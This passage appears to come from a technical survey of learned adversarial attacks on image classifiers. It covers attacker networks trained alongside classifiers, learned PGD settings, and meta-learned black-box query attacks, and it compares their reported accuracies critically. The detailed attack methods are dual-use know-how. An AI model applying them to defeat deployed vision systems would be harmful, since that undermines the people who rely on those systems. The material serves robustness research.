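where $L(x)$ is short for the classifier's loss on $x$ and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ clips the perturbation to the budget. Training with the gradient attacker takes three forward passes per batch. The first yields the gradient, the second runs the attacker, and the third computes the classifier's loss on the perturbed images. The attacker's weights then move to raise that loss and the classifier's weights to lower it.

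The table gives the accuracy of the resulting CIFAR-10 classifiers in percent, at a perturbation budget of 0.031.

| Attack used in training | No attack | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87.30 | 47.04 | not reported | 1,310.8 |
| Naive attacker | 94.53 | 0.01 | not reported | 293.7 |
| Gradient attacker | 85.84 | 51.17 | 47.72 | 617.5 |
| Two-step attacker | 85.35 | 54.32 | 52.12 | 805.1 |

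Training with the naive attacker produced a classifier with high clean accuracy and no robustness. Jiang and colleagues say the attacker's training is very unstable without gradient information. The classifier presumably learned to resist only the perturbations the attacker was producing at the time, so PGD could still find others that fooled it.

The gradient-based attackers did much better, and took roughly half to two thirds of the time that PGD training did. The improvement on CIFAR-10 is hard to judge, though, because Jiang and colleagues copied the accuracy of the PGD-trained classifier from Mądry and colleagues' paper, which gives no result for this 100-step attack. Going from 20 to 100 steps lowered the accuracy of the classifier trained with the gradient attacker by 3.45 percentage points, almost as much as its apparent lead over the baseline. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with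 100 classes, Jiang and colleagues trained the baseline themselves. Under 100 steps of PGD it was 22.06% accurate, compared with 26.69% for the classifier trained with the gradient attacker and 29.75% for the one trained with the two-step attacker.

They also tested the trained attackers as standalone attacks. The gradient attacker, using a single gradient, reduced its own classifier's accuracy to 49.68%, and the two-step attacker reduced its classifier's to 52.71%. Both were stronger than 20 steps of PGD and weaker than 100, which is a very good result for one or two gradients. But they tested each attacker only on the classifier it had trained with, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would work on any other.

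The attacker's design affects what the classifier learns in ways that PGD may not reveal. Jiang and colleagues built a "slim" version of their attacker network that needs less computation because it shrinks the image inside the network and then enlarges it again. A classifier trained with the slim gradient attacker kept 53.02% accuracy under 20-step PGD, slightly more than with the full-size attacker. Under an attack with the Carlini-Wagner loss, it kept only 42.72%, compared with 53.5% for the full-size version. That loss is the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the correct class, so it directly measures how close the classifier is to a mistake.

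These attackers are also deterministic, which may be a weakness. For a given image and weights, they always return the same perturbation, so the classifier is trained on one failure where there may be many. Jang, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense via Learning to Generate Diverse Attacks*, used a generator that takes random input and builds its perturbation over repeated passes. According to *Robustness-via-Synthesis* (2021), the repeated passes are meant to make the perturbations strong, and an extra loss term enforces their diversity. Jang and colleagues reported more robust classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but later tests were less favorable.

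### A recurrent rule for each pixel

Xiong and Hsieh began by checking that a better attack during training produces a more robust classifier. They left the objective of adversarial training alone and changed only how PGD chooses its step size, using backtracking line search. At each step, the search starts with a large step size $\alpha$ and halves it until

$$L(x' + \alpha p) \ge L(x') + c\,\alpha\, p^{\mathsf T} p, \qquad p = \nabla_{x'} L(x'), \quad c = 10^{-4},$$

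that is, until the loss rises by at least a small fraction of what the gradient predicts. On MNIST, a classifier trained with ordinary ten-step PGD kept 87.33% under PGD and 86.09% under PGD with line search. The classifier trained with line search kept 88.71% and 88.00%. So the search made the attack stronger, and training against the stronger attack added almost two percentage points under the harder test. Line search needs several extra loss computations per step, which makes it too slow for regular use in training. Xiong and Hsieh wanted a network that would choose good steps without the search.

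Their attacker applies one small recurrent network to every pixel value separately. The pixels share the network's weights, but each has its own memory $h_t$. With $g_t$ as the gradient for one pixel, the update is

$$h_{t+1} = \tanh(U g_t + W h_t), \qquad \delta_t = \tanh(V h_{t+1}), \qquad x'_{t+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal{B}_\varepsilon(x)}(x'_t + \delta_t).$$

The paper's equations compute the output from the memory before the current gradient updates it. Because the memory starts at zero, the first step would also be zero, so the version here computes the output after the update, as recurrent networks usually do.

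Suppose the memory has size one, with $U = 2$, $W = 0.5$ and $V = 1$. Changes to the pixel are measured in units of $\varepsilon$, and the gradients at three successive steps are 0.5, 0.5 and −0.1. The memory becomes $\tanh(2 \times 0.5) = 0.76$ at the first step, and the output is $\tanh(0.76) = 0.64$. The memory becomes $\tanh(1 + 0.5 \times 0.76) = 0.88$ at the second step and $\tanh(-0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.88) = 0.24$ at the third. The last column shows where PGD would put the pixel with the same gradients and a step size of a quarter of the budget.

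| Step | Gradient | Memory | Output | Total change before projection | After projection | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 1.35 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | −0.1 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 1.23 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

The second step overshoots the budget, and the projection returns the pixel to the edge of the ball. At the third step the gradient is slightly negative. PGD, which uses only the gradient's sign, moves the pixel back by a full step. The recurrent rule still moves the pixel up, because the memory of two clearly positive gradients outweighs one weakly negative one. The projection cancels that move, so the pixel stays at the edge. With these weights, the recurrent rule would reverse direction only if the gradient fell below about −0.22. Whether ignoring a small reversal helps depends on the loss surface, and training sets $U$,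 $W$ and $V$ according to what has raised the loss.

Xiong and Hsieh removed the constant bias terms that recurrent networks normally add inside both tanh functions. Suppose the attack has already found the best image, so that the gradient and the memory are both zero. Without biases, the network's next step is also zero. With a bias of 0.1 in the output, the network would still move the pixel by $\tanh(0.1) \approx 0.1$ at every step, and ten such steps would use up the whole budget. Training could in principle drive the biases to zero, but Xiong and Hsieh think this unlikely when each attack lasts only a few steps.

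The network in the experiments has a memory of size ten, so $U$ and $V$ have ten entries each and $W$ has 100. That makes 120 parameters, compared with 500,944 in Jang and colleagues' generator.

### Training the optimizer and the classifier

For a run of $T$ steps, the optimizer's weights $\phi$ maximize

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\, L\big(f_\theta(x'_t(\phi)), y\big), \qquad w_t = t.$$

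Andrychowicz and colleagues had weighted all steps equally. With $T = 10$ and $w_t = t$, the weights rise from 1/55 of the total at the first step to 10/55 at the last. The last step has the most weight because the classifier trains on the final image, but the optimizer is still trained to raise the loss early. Xiong and Hsieh found that including the intermediate steps improved performance. They did not encounter the exploding gradients that can spoil long unrolled runs, and they attributed this to the short horizon.

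For each batch, the training loop does the following:

1. It adds very slight random noise to every image and sets all memories to zero.
2. It runs the learned optimizer for ten steps and adds up the classifier's losses, multiplying the loss after step $t$ by $t$.
3. It updates $\phi$ to increase this weighted sum.
4. It updates the classifier's weights $\theta$ to decrease the loss on the final images alone.

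On CIFAR-10 with VGG-16, an epoch of training with the recurrent attacker took 268.5 seconds, compared with 122.2 for ordinary adversarial training with ten-step PGD and 1,972 for Jang and colleagues' learned attacker. Xiong and Hsieh gave every method ten attack steps and did not compare methods at equal training time, so running PGD for more steps during training might have produced some of the same improvement.

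They also used the optimizer with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training by Zhang and colleagues (2019). TRADES trains the classifier on clean images and adds a penalty if its output changes under perturbation:

$$\min_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(f(x), y) + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\max_{x' \in \mathcal{B}_\varepsilon(x)} L(f(x), f(x'))\Big].$$

The inner maximum is again a problem that PGD normally solves, so the recurrent network can take its place.

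### What the learned steps found

The next table gives the accuracy, in percent, of five VGG-16 classifiers on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255. The learned attack is always the optimizer that Xiong and Hsieh trained with ordinary adversarial training, so its training involved only one of the five classifiers. They ran five random seeds for each training method and reported the lowest accuracy.

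| Training method | No attack | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps | Carlini-Wagner, 100 steps | Learned, 10 steps | Learned, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with PGD | 81.11 | 42.32 | 40.75 | 42.26 | 41.07 | 40.70 |
| TRADES with PGD | 78.08 | 48.83 | 48.30 | 45.94 | 48.38 | 48.27 |
| Jang and colleagues | 77.47 | 35.49 | 34.27 | 35.31 | 34.54 | 34.19 |
| Adversarial training with learned optimizer | 81.22 | 44.98 | 42.89 | 43.67 | 43.21 | 42.89 |
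| TRADES with learned optimizer | 80.76 | 50.23 | 49.42 | 47.23 | 49.49 | 49.28 |

On the ordinary adversarially trained model, ten learned steps reduced accuracy to 41.07%, 1.25 points lower than ten PGD steps and 0.32 points higher than 100. The learned optimizer achieved about 80% of the extra reduction gained by extending PGD from ten steps to 100, with a tenth of the gradient evaluations. Its lead over PGD in the loss curves was largest in the first few steps. Although trained for only ten steps, the optimizer remained effective when run for longer. After 40 steps, it matched or slightly beat 100 PGD steps on all five classifiers, by at most 0.14 points.

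The learned rule reached the known failure rate faster but found hardly any failures beyond it, which is close to what Mądry and colleagues' conjecture predicts for an attack that uses only gradients of the loss. The PGD runs all used a fixed step size, and Xiong and Hsieh did not compare the learned rule with Auto-PGD.

On TRADES, changing the loss had a larger effect than learning the optimizer. Ten learned steps left accuracy at 48.38%, 0.45 points lower than ten steps of PGD, and 100 steps of PGD left it at 48.30%. The Carlini-Wagner loss left it at 45.94%, exposing about 2.4 points of weakness that the attacks on the cross-entropy had missed. On the ordinary adversarially trained model, however, the Carlini-Wagner attack was weaker than the learned one. No single loss was best for every classifier, and an optimizer could also be trained on a different loss.

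The learned optimizer helped modestly as a defense. Under the strongest attack compared for each classifier, it raised the robust accuracy of ordinary adversarial training from 40.75% to 42.89% and that of TRADES from 45.94% to 47.23%. On the larger Wide ResNet architecture, the gains were 0.85 and 1.43 points. Adversarial examples generated on other models were much weaker against these classifiers than direct attacks, so this test showed no sign of gradient masking.

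The first three rows also give evidence on whether an attacker trained with one classifier works on others. The recurrent optimizer beat ten-step PGD in all three, and it did so on MNIST and with Wide ResNet too. Jang and colleagues' generator did not transfer this way. With ten steps, it was weaker than ten-step PGD on every classifier in the three comparisons, including those trained by their own method. On the adversarially trained VGG-16 model, for example, it left 43.55% accuracy.

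The difference in size may explain part of this. A rule with 120 parameters that processes one pixel's gradients at a time has far less room to store patterns that work only on its own classifier than a convolutional network with half a million parameters. The test was still easy, because the classifiers within each comparison shared an architecture and a dataset, and all the defended ones had gone through some form of adversarial training.

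### Learning the settings of PGD

*LAS-AT* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) keeps PGD as the update rule and trains a network to choose its settings. This strategy network takes an image and outputs probabilities for the perturbation budget (3 to 15 brightness steps), the step size (1 to 6) and the number of iterations (3 to 15). The method samples a combination from these probabilities, runs PGD with it, and trains the classifier on the result. Different images can therefore get different attacks, and the attacks can change during training.

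To score a combination, the method adds three quantities, $L_1 + 2L_2 + 4L_3$:

- $L_1$ is the classifier's loss on the adversarial image.
- $L_2$ is high if the classifier, after one training step on that image, has a low loss under a standard PGD attack with a budget of 8, a step size of 2 and ten iterations.
- $L_3$ is high if the same updated classifier has a low loss on the clean image.

With $L_1$ alone, the strategy network could score well simply by choosing the largest budget, since a larger ball contains images with higher losses. The other two terms depend on the classifier that results from training on the attack.

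No gradient can flow back through a choice such as the number of iterations. Jia and colleagues therefore used REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning method that needs only the score. It estimates the gradient of the expected score $J$ as

$$\nabla_\phi J \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \big(L_1 + 2L_2 + 4L_3\big)_n\, \nabla_\phi \log p_\phi(a_n \mid x_n),$$

where $a_n$ is the combination drawn for image $x_n$ and $\phi$ now stands for the weights of the strategy network. Over many draws, combinations with higher scores become more likely. Training a ResNet-18 classifier took 365 minutes with the update schedule that Jia and colleagues chose, compared with 261 for PGD training.

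Jia and colleagues tested their classifiers with AutoAttack, which makes the results easier to trust than if they had used only PGD. The table gives robust accuracy in percent for a Wide ResNet.

| Base method | CIFAR-10, fixed settings | CIFAR-10, learned settings | CIFAR-100, fixed settings | CIFAR-100, learned settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with PGD | 51.69 | 53.58 | 27.86 | 29.03 |
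| TRADES | 53.40 | 54.15 | 25.94 | 28.12 |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 53.90 | 55.52 | 28.86 | 30.77 |

Adversarial weight perturbation, the third method, also perturbs the classifier's weights during training. The learned settings helped in all six cases, by 0.75 to 2.2 points. On a much larger network, the best combination reached 57.61% on CIFAR-10, compared with 57.20% for the best previous model trained without extra data.

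It's less clear how much of this comes from choosing settings for each image. Early in training, the strategy network used the whole range of budgets. Later it concentrated on a few large ones, so the classifier was training on bigger perturbations than the 8 brightness steps in the test. A fixed schedule with growing budgets might have some of the same effect. Under 20-step PGD, the learned settings beat three hand-designed weak-to-strong schedules by more than five points, but the figures for those schedules came from an earlier paper. Jia and colleagues also ran random search and two automatic search methods over the same ranges of settings, and all three produced less robust classifiers. This is better evidence that learning to choose the settings adds something beyond access to larger budgets.

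With a ResNet-18 classifier, the extra scoring terms raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack slightly, from 49.06% with $L_1$ alone to 49.89% with all three terms. Jia and colleagues did not use the trained strategy network to attack other classifiers, so it is unknown whether its choices would make PGD a better test.

### The defenses under later attacks

Croce and Hein tested two of Jang and colleagues' classifiers when they introduced AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell from the reported 37.40% to 34.95%, about the same drop as for many other adversarially trained models. On MNIST, it fell from 94.61% to 87.99%. Almost all of the MNIST drop came from Square Attack, a random search method, which reduced robust accuracy to 88.00%. The three gradient-based attacks left it between 93.56% and 94.74%.

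Training against a generator of diverse perturbations had thus left many failures in the classifier, which an attack with no gradient and no training found. In the same evaluation, Mądry and colleagues' MNIST classifier, trained with plain PGD, kept 88.50% accuracy, so training with the learned attacker had produced no more robustness than training with PGD. Xiong and Hsieh found a similar result on CIFAR-10. With the same VGG-16 architecture, Jang and colleagues' method kept 34.27% accuracy under the strongest attack tried, compared with 40.75% for ordinary adversarial training. Xiong and Hsieh were testing a competitor's method, but they used its published code and recommended settings.

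The highest numbers in Jiang and colleagues' paper also look doubtful. They come from a variant built on adversarial interpolation training, which softens the training labels and uses an attack that pushes an image's internal features away from those of another randomly chosen image. Zhang and Xu, who developed adversarial interpolation training, reported 68.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but AutoAttack reduced it to 36.45%. Auto-PGD left 71.40% with the cross-entropy loss but 37.54% with the DLR loss, so the apparent robustness depended almost entirely on the attacker's choice of loss.

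Jiang and colleagues replaced the one-step attack in this method with their gradient attacker and reported 79.20% accuracy under 100-step PGD and 73.46% with the Carlini-Wagner loss. Croce and Hein did not test that version. Since it uses the same objective and softened labels as the original, which lost 32 points, its real robustness is probably far lower than reported.

Croce and Hein's evaluation also left out Jiang and colleagues' other classifiers and those of Xiong and Hsieh. AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model by three points, which is more than the recurrent optimizer gained over PGD training in any of its CIFAR-10 comparisons. AutoAttack would probably lower both accuracies in such a comparison, and the gain would remain only if they fell by similar amounts.

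## Attacks meta-learned across models and images, 2019 to 2022

An attacker trained together with a classifier can use that classifier's gradients, but a black-box attacker has to estimate them from the model's outputs, which takes many queries for every step on every image. Between 2019 and 2022, several groups tried to reduce the number of queries through meta-learning, training on some images and models so that attacks on others would need less feedback.

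### Estimating a gradient from queries

Let $\ell(x)$ be the attacker's loss, computed from the model's output, with lower values meaning that the attack is closer to success. Ruan, Xiong and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Learn by Zeroth-Order Oracle*, write the usual estimate of its gradient as

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{\mu q}\sum_{i=1}^{q}\big[\ell(x + \mu u_i) - \ell(x)\big]\,u_i.$$

Each $u_i$ is a random direction with $d$ entries drawn from a standard normal distribution, and $\mu$ is a small distance. The attacker submits $x$ once and $x + \mu u_i$ for each direction, for a total of $q + 1$ queries. If the loss rises from 2.000 to 2.003 when $\mu$ is 0.01, the slope along $u_i$ is about 0.3, and the sum includes $0.3\,u_i$. Researchers call such methods zeroth-order because they use loss values but no derivatives.

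The estimate is right on average but very noisy. For small $\mu$, each term is close to $(u_i^{\mathsf T} g)\,u_i$, where $g$ is the true gradient. The average of this expression is $g$, but its expected squared length is $(d+2)\|g\|^2$. With $q$ independent directions, the expected squared error is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{g} - g\|^2 \approx \frac{d+1}{q}\,\|g\|^2.$$

The error grows with the dimension $d$ because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to the gradient. A query measures the slope along $u_i$, but the estimate includes all of $u_i$, most of which is perpendicular to the gradient.

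A CIFAR-10 image has $32 \times 32 \times 3 = 3{,}072$ values. With 50 directions, the expected squared error of the gradient estimate is about 61 times the squared length of the gradient. The cosine similarity between the estimate and the gradient is typically about 0.13, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are at right angles. An attacker would need 3,073 directions at each step to reduce the expected squared error to the squared length of the gradient.

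Changing one value of an image at a time gives an accurate estimate of the gradient but takes two queries per value, or 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 image. *Query-Efficient Meta Attack to Deep Neural Networks* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reports that one such estimate takes more than 20,000 queries on tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

### ZO-LSTM

Ruan and colleagues kept the random-direction estimate and trained two small recurrent networks, of the long short-term memory (LSTM) type, to use it better. They called the method ZO-LSTM.

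The first network, the UpdateRNN, receives the gradient estimate and outputs the change to the image. It is a coordinate-wise rule like the one that Xiong and Hsieh, who co-wrote the paper, later used with exact gradients. Its memory helps smooth out noise from one step to the next.

The second network, the QueryRNN, controls which pixels the attack explores. For each pixel value, it receives the previous gradient estimate and the previous update, and outputs a variance. The attack then draws its next random directions from $\mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma_t)$, where $\Sigma_t$ is the diagonal matrix of these variances. Pixels with a high variance change more in the trial images, so the attacker learns more about them. Suppose the whole gradient lies in 300 of the 3,072 values and the attack samples only those. With 50 directions, the squared error of the gradient estimate falls from 61 times the squared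 length of the gradient to about six times, with no extra queries.

Uneven sampling also biases the gradient estimate, whose average is now $\Sigma_t g$. If two pixels both have a gradient of 1 and the network assigns them variances of 1.5 and 0.5, their estimates average 1.5 and 0.5. The attack could then keep neglecting the second pixel. To limit this, ZO-LSTM randomly uses either the predicted variances or equal ones, each with probability 1/2. When Ruan and colleagues used the predicted variances more often, the attack converged in fewer steps but reached a higher loss.

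The two networks share a training objective, which weights the losses along the run as Xiong and Hsieh later did and adds a small penalty on variances far from 1. For stability, Ruan and colleagues first trained the UpdateRNN with equal variances, then froze its weights and trained the QueryRNN.

Training requires the gradient of the attacker's loss, even though the finished attack does not. Ruan and colleagues suggest either assuming that the gradient is available during training or estimating it one pixel value at a time. On CIFAR-10, estimation takes 6,144 queries per step, so a single pass over 100 images with 200 steps each would take about 123 million queries. An attacker with only black-box access to the target would have to attack a great many images before the learned attack saved more queries than its training used.

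### What ZO-LSTM was tested on

The experiments used one classifier for MNIST, with 99.2% accuracy, and one for CIFAR-10, with 82.7%. For each, Ruan and colleagues picked 100 correctly classified test images to train the optimizer and another 100 to test it on the same classifier. Each gradient estimate used 20 random directions on MNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10. The attack minimized

$$\max\Big\{F_y(x') - \max_{j \ne y} F_j(x'),\, 0\Big\} + c\,\|x' - x\|_1,$$

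where $F_j$ is the log-probability of class $j$. The first term is zero once the classifier is wrong. The second penalizes the total change to the image, so there was no fixed perturbation budget.

On both datasets, ZO-LSTM reduced the average loss faster than three hand-designed zeroth-order optimizers and reached a lower final loss. The comparison was fair in that Ruan and colleagues tuned the learning rates of the hand-designed optimizers and gave every method the same number of directions per step. But those three optimizers drew their directions without guidance, so more query-efficient attacks were possible. The loss curves also don't show how many attacks would succeed within fixed query and perturbation budgets.

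Removing either network slowed the attack, raised its final loss, or did both. Ruan and colleagues also replaced the QueryRNN with guided evolution strategies, a hand-designed method that favors directions suggested by earlier estimates. The hand-designed method sped up convergence on MNIST, though much less than the QueryRNN did, and had a negligible effect on CIFAR-10.

Two further experiments support the idea that the QueryRNN reduces noise. On MNIST, the QueryRNN raised the cosine similarity between the estimated and true gradients, and the improvement grew with the number of directions. Ruan and colleagues also varied the dimension of the problem by optimizing perturbations on grids from 7 × 7 to 28 × 28 and enlarging them to fit the image. Without the QueryRNN, the number of steps needed for a first success rose steeply with dimension. Adding the QueryRNN helped at every grid size,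 with the largest benefit at 28 × 28.

Ruan and colleagues also used a ZO-LSTM optimizer trained on MNIST to attack the CIFAR-10 classifier, multiplying its updates by a factor tuned on the new task. It did about as well as an optimizer trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch. The two classifiers have different architectures and take images of different sizes, so the learned rule cannot depend much on the details of one model. It does depend on the scale of the gradients, so the extra factor was necessary.

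These tests used new images in the first case and a new dataset and classifier in the second. Ruan and colleagues reported no attack on a defended model, and some defenses would probably cause difficulties that were absent from ZO-LSTM's training. If a defense randomizes the model, for example, the two losses in each difference also vary by chance, and dividing by the small number $\mu$ amplifies that variation.

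### Meta Attack

Du and colleagues used other models to predict the target's gradient. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and expands it again, to map an image to the gradient of the attacker's loss at that image. The training data came from several source classifiers whose gradients they could compute. *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks* (2021) later framed the problem the same way, with full access during training and limited queries afterward.

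Each source classifier counts as one task. For task $i$, the training loss $L_i$ is the squared difference between the predicted and true gradients on a few images. Meta Attack combines the tasks with Reptile, a simpler relative of Finn and colleagues' method:

$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha\nabla_\theta L_i(\theta), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\epsilon}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\theta_i' - \theta).$$

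The shared weights $\theta$ move toward the average of the adapted weights, and no gradient has to pass through the inner step. With a single inner step, as in the printed algorithm, $\theta_i' - \theta$ equals $-\alpha\nabla_\theta L_i(\theta)$, so the update is ordinary gradient descent on the average loss over the source models. Du and colleagues also allow several inner steps, which would make the procedure different from ordinary joint training.

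An attack on a CIFAR-10 image proceeds as follows:

1. The autoencoder predicts the gradient at the current image.
2. The attack selects the 500 pixel values with the largest predicted gradients and changes only those.
3. It queries the target to check whether the label has changed.
4. At every fifth step, it measures the gradient at the selected values with two queries each. It then fine-tunes the autoencoder to match the measurements.

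Only the last step requires many queries (1,000). The attack averaged 1,583 queries per image on CIFAR-10, so it typically measured the gradient only once or twice.

For CIFAR-10, Du and colleagues used two VGG networks and GoogLeNet as source models and attacked a ResNet-18. For tiny-ImageNet, they trained on two VGG networks and a ResNet-18 and attacked a VGG-19 and a ResNet-34. The table compares the success rate and average queries per image of Meta Attack with those of AutoZOOM, an earlier zeroth-order attack that saves queries by searching a lower-dimensional space. The results cover 1,000 test images from each dataset. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs a particular wrong label.

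| Target model | AutoZOOM, untargeted | Meta Attack, untargeted | AutoZOOM, targeted | Meta Attack, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100%, 2,412 | 100%, 749 | 95%, 6,174 | 100%, 1,299 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 100%, 3,112 | 94%, 1,583 | 100%, 9,082 | 93%, 3,667 |
| tiny-ImageNet, VGG-19 | 100%, 8,904 | 99%, 3,278 | 87%, 53,778 | 54%, 11,498 |
| tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-34 | 100%, 9,770 | 99%, 3,268 | 95%, 52,174 | 54%, 12,897 |

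In untargeted attacks, Meta Attack used between a third and a half as many queries as AutoZOOM, and its success rate was at most six percentage points lower. Its targeted attacks on tiny-ImageNet succeeded much less often, on only 54% of images. The autoencoder takes the image as input but not the desired label, and its training gradients came from an untargeted loss. Only the occasional measurements give it information about the desired label, which may explain the drop. On the ResNet-34, its predictions had a cosine similarity of 0.356 with the true gradient in untargeted attacks but 0.225 in targeted ones.

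The autoencoder also transferred between datasets. One trained on CIFAR-10 and used to attack the tiny-ImageNet models succeeded in 99% of untargeted attacks, with 8% to 11% more queries than one trained on tiny-ImageNet. In targeted attacks on the ResNet-34, it succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 54% for the one trained on tiny-ImageNet.

### How much the meta-training contributes

Much of Meta Attack's performance comes from fine-tuning. When Du and colleagues started from random weights, the attack still succeeded on many images. Across the three datasets, meta-training raised the success rate by 7% on average and cut queries by 30%. This saving is real but much smaller than the gap between Meta Attack and most of the older attacks in the comparison.

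Another experiment on MNIST suggests that the variety of source models matters. The meta-trained autoencoder needed 1,103 queries per image, compared with 1,899 for one trained on a single source model and 1,721 for one with random weights, although the single-model autoencoder succeeded more often than the random one. Exact gradients mattered less, since the attack needed 1,130 queries when Du and colleagues trained on gradients estimated from queries to the source models.

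Du and colleagues label 1,103 as the result reported in the paper, but the main comparison lists 749. The targeted figures also differ, at 1,971 and 1,299. Even the higher numbers are well below AutoZOOM's, so the conclusion holds, but the size of the reduction on MNIST is uncertain.

*Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021) compares 20 black-box attacks using published results. It did not rerun the attacks, so it does not independently replicate Meta Attack. The study sorts success rates by whether they require misclassification, limit the number of queries, and limit the size of the perturbation. Meta Attack's rates require only misclassification. An attack without the two limits should succeed more often than one with them, so Mahmood and Rathbun warn against comparing such rates directly.

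Du and colleagues limited the number of queries in one test. Meta Attack succeeded more often than AutoZOOM and the older zeroth-order attack ZOO at every limit they tried on CIFAR-10 and tiny-ImageNet. They did not limit the size of the perturbations, and on CIFAR-10 Meta Attack's were larger than AutoZOOM's, with an average length of 0.34 compared with 0.28 in untargeted attacks and 0.77 compared with 0.51 in targeted ones. Larger perturbations may therefore account for some of the saving in queries.

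All of Meta Attack's targets were ordinary classifiers, so the experiments tested transfer to new architectures without any defense. An adversarially trained target would be harder because the autoencoder has learned the gradients of undefended models and would have to adjust to different ones with one or two measurements.

### Other ways to use source models

Other parts of an attack can also be meta-learned. *Simulating Unknown Target Models for Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks* (2020) meta-trains a substitute classifier on the outputs of many networks. The attack fine-tunes the substitute on the target's outputs, then sends some of the queries to the substitute instead of the target. *Boosting Black-Box Adversarial Attacks with Meta Learning* (2022) meta-trains a starting perturbation. This perturbation alone fools the target on some images, and for the rest the attack continues with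 gradient estimates from random directions.

The search can also be guided without meta-training. Mahmood and Rathbun describe P-RGF, which biases its random directions toward the gradient of one ordinary source model. P-RGF serves the same purpose as ZO-LSTM's QueryRNN but requires no trained optimizer. They also describe TREMBA, which trains a perturbation generator on a source model and then searches over the generator's compressed internal representation instead of the pixels.

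The results for TREMBA and P-RGF come from TREMBA's own paper. The target was a ResNet-34 trained on ImageNet, and the perturbation budget was 0.05. TREMBA needed an average of 27 queries for untargeted attacks and 443 for targeted ones, compared with 328 and 5,498 for P-RGF. All four success rates were above 98%. At the same budget, Square Attack, which uses neither training nor a source model, needed 73 queries on a ResNet-50. A trained component can evidently save many queries on ordinary classifiers, but a good hand-designed search comes closer to matching it than the baselines in the ZO-LSTM and Meta Attack papers suggest.

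### One perturbation for many images

A universal perturbation has to fool a model on images that the attacker did not use to make it. Zhao, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Generate Image Source-Agnostic Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, tried to learn one from four images. On CIFAR-10, the pattern made with PGD fooled the model on all four images but on fewer than 30% of new images from the same classes.

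They trained a coordinate-wise recurrent optimizer to close this gap. Each training task has a set of seen images and a set of unseen ones. The optimizer updates the perturbation $\delta_i$ using only the seen images, and its own weights $\phi$ then minimize the loss on the unseen images:

$$\min_\phi\, \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\ell_i\big(\delta_i^{(k)}(\phi);\ \text{unseen images}\big).$$

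ZO-LSTM has no such split within a task, since it optimizes and scores each perturbation on the same image. Meta-learned starting weights would not work across all the datasets here, because a perturbation for a 28 × 28 gray image does not fit a 32 × 32 color one, whereas a coordinate-wise rule can be applied to images of any size.

The next table gives success rates, in percent, on unseen images after training on MNIST alone. All the learned attacks estimated gradients from queries. The singular-vector method is a hand-designed way to construct universal perturbations.

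| Method | MNIST, LeNet | CIFAR-10, LeNet | CIFAR-10, VGG-11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Singular vectors | 63 | 42 | 38 |
| Learned optimizer, no split | 100 | 40 | 36 |
| Learned optimizer, seen/unseen split | 100 | 50 | 48 |

Both learned optimizers succeeded every time on the dataset used in training. On CIFAR-10, the one trained without the split did no better than the singular-vector method, so it lost its advantage when the dataset and model changed. Training with the split raised success there by 10 to 12 points. When Zhao and colleagues added CIFAR-10 tasks to the training, success on CIFAR-10 rose to 100%, which shows how much the optimizer still depended on training on similar problems. The attacks penalized the size of perturbations but set no fixed budget, each test task had only four unseen images, and the reported targets included no defended models.

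### Meta Gradient Adversarial Attack

Meta Gradient Adversarial Attack (MGAA) trains no network, despite its name. In the paper of the same name, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) state that it is "actually not a meta-learning framework". It borrows meta-learning's division into a training step and a test step and applies it to the image itself.

MGAA makes adversarial images on a collection of ten source models, in the hope that they will also fool a target it cannot query. Each iteration has three parts:

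1. It draws several source models at random, five in the main experiments, and takes $K$ gradient steps against their combined output. This is the "meta-train" step, and it moves the image from $x_i$ to $x_{i,K}$.
2. It draws one more source model and takes a single gradient step against it, from $x_{i,K}$ to $x_{i,\mathrm{mt}}$. This "meta-test" step stands in for an attack on an unknown model.
3. It goes back to the image from before the iteration and adds only the change from the meta-test step: $x_{i+1} = x_i + (x_{i,\mathrm{mt}} - x_{i,K})$.

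Each iteration draws new models. Nothing carries over from one image to the next, so MGAA is a hand-designed attack with a meta-learning structure, and every image needs the full procedure. With 40 iterations and $K = 8$, that takes $40 \times (5 \times 8 + 1) = 1{,}640$ gradient evaluations per image.

Yuan and colleagues did attack defended models. The table gives untargeted success rates (%) for TI-DIM, a hand-designed transfer attack, used alone and inside MGAA. The perturbation budget was 16 brightness steps on ImageNet and 8 on CIFAR-10.

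| Defended target | TI-DIM | MGAA with TI-DIM |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, adversarially trained Inception-v3 | 96.3 | 99.1 |
| ImageNet, random resizing and padding | 96.7 | 99.4 |
| ImageNet, certified defense | 67.8 | 71.6 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained GoogLeNet | 93.61 | 98.76 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained ResNet-18 | 46.69 | 68.77 |
| CIFAR-10, k-winners-take-all | 96.50 | 97.35 |
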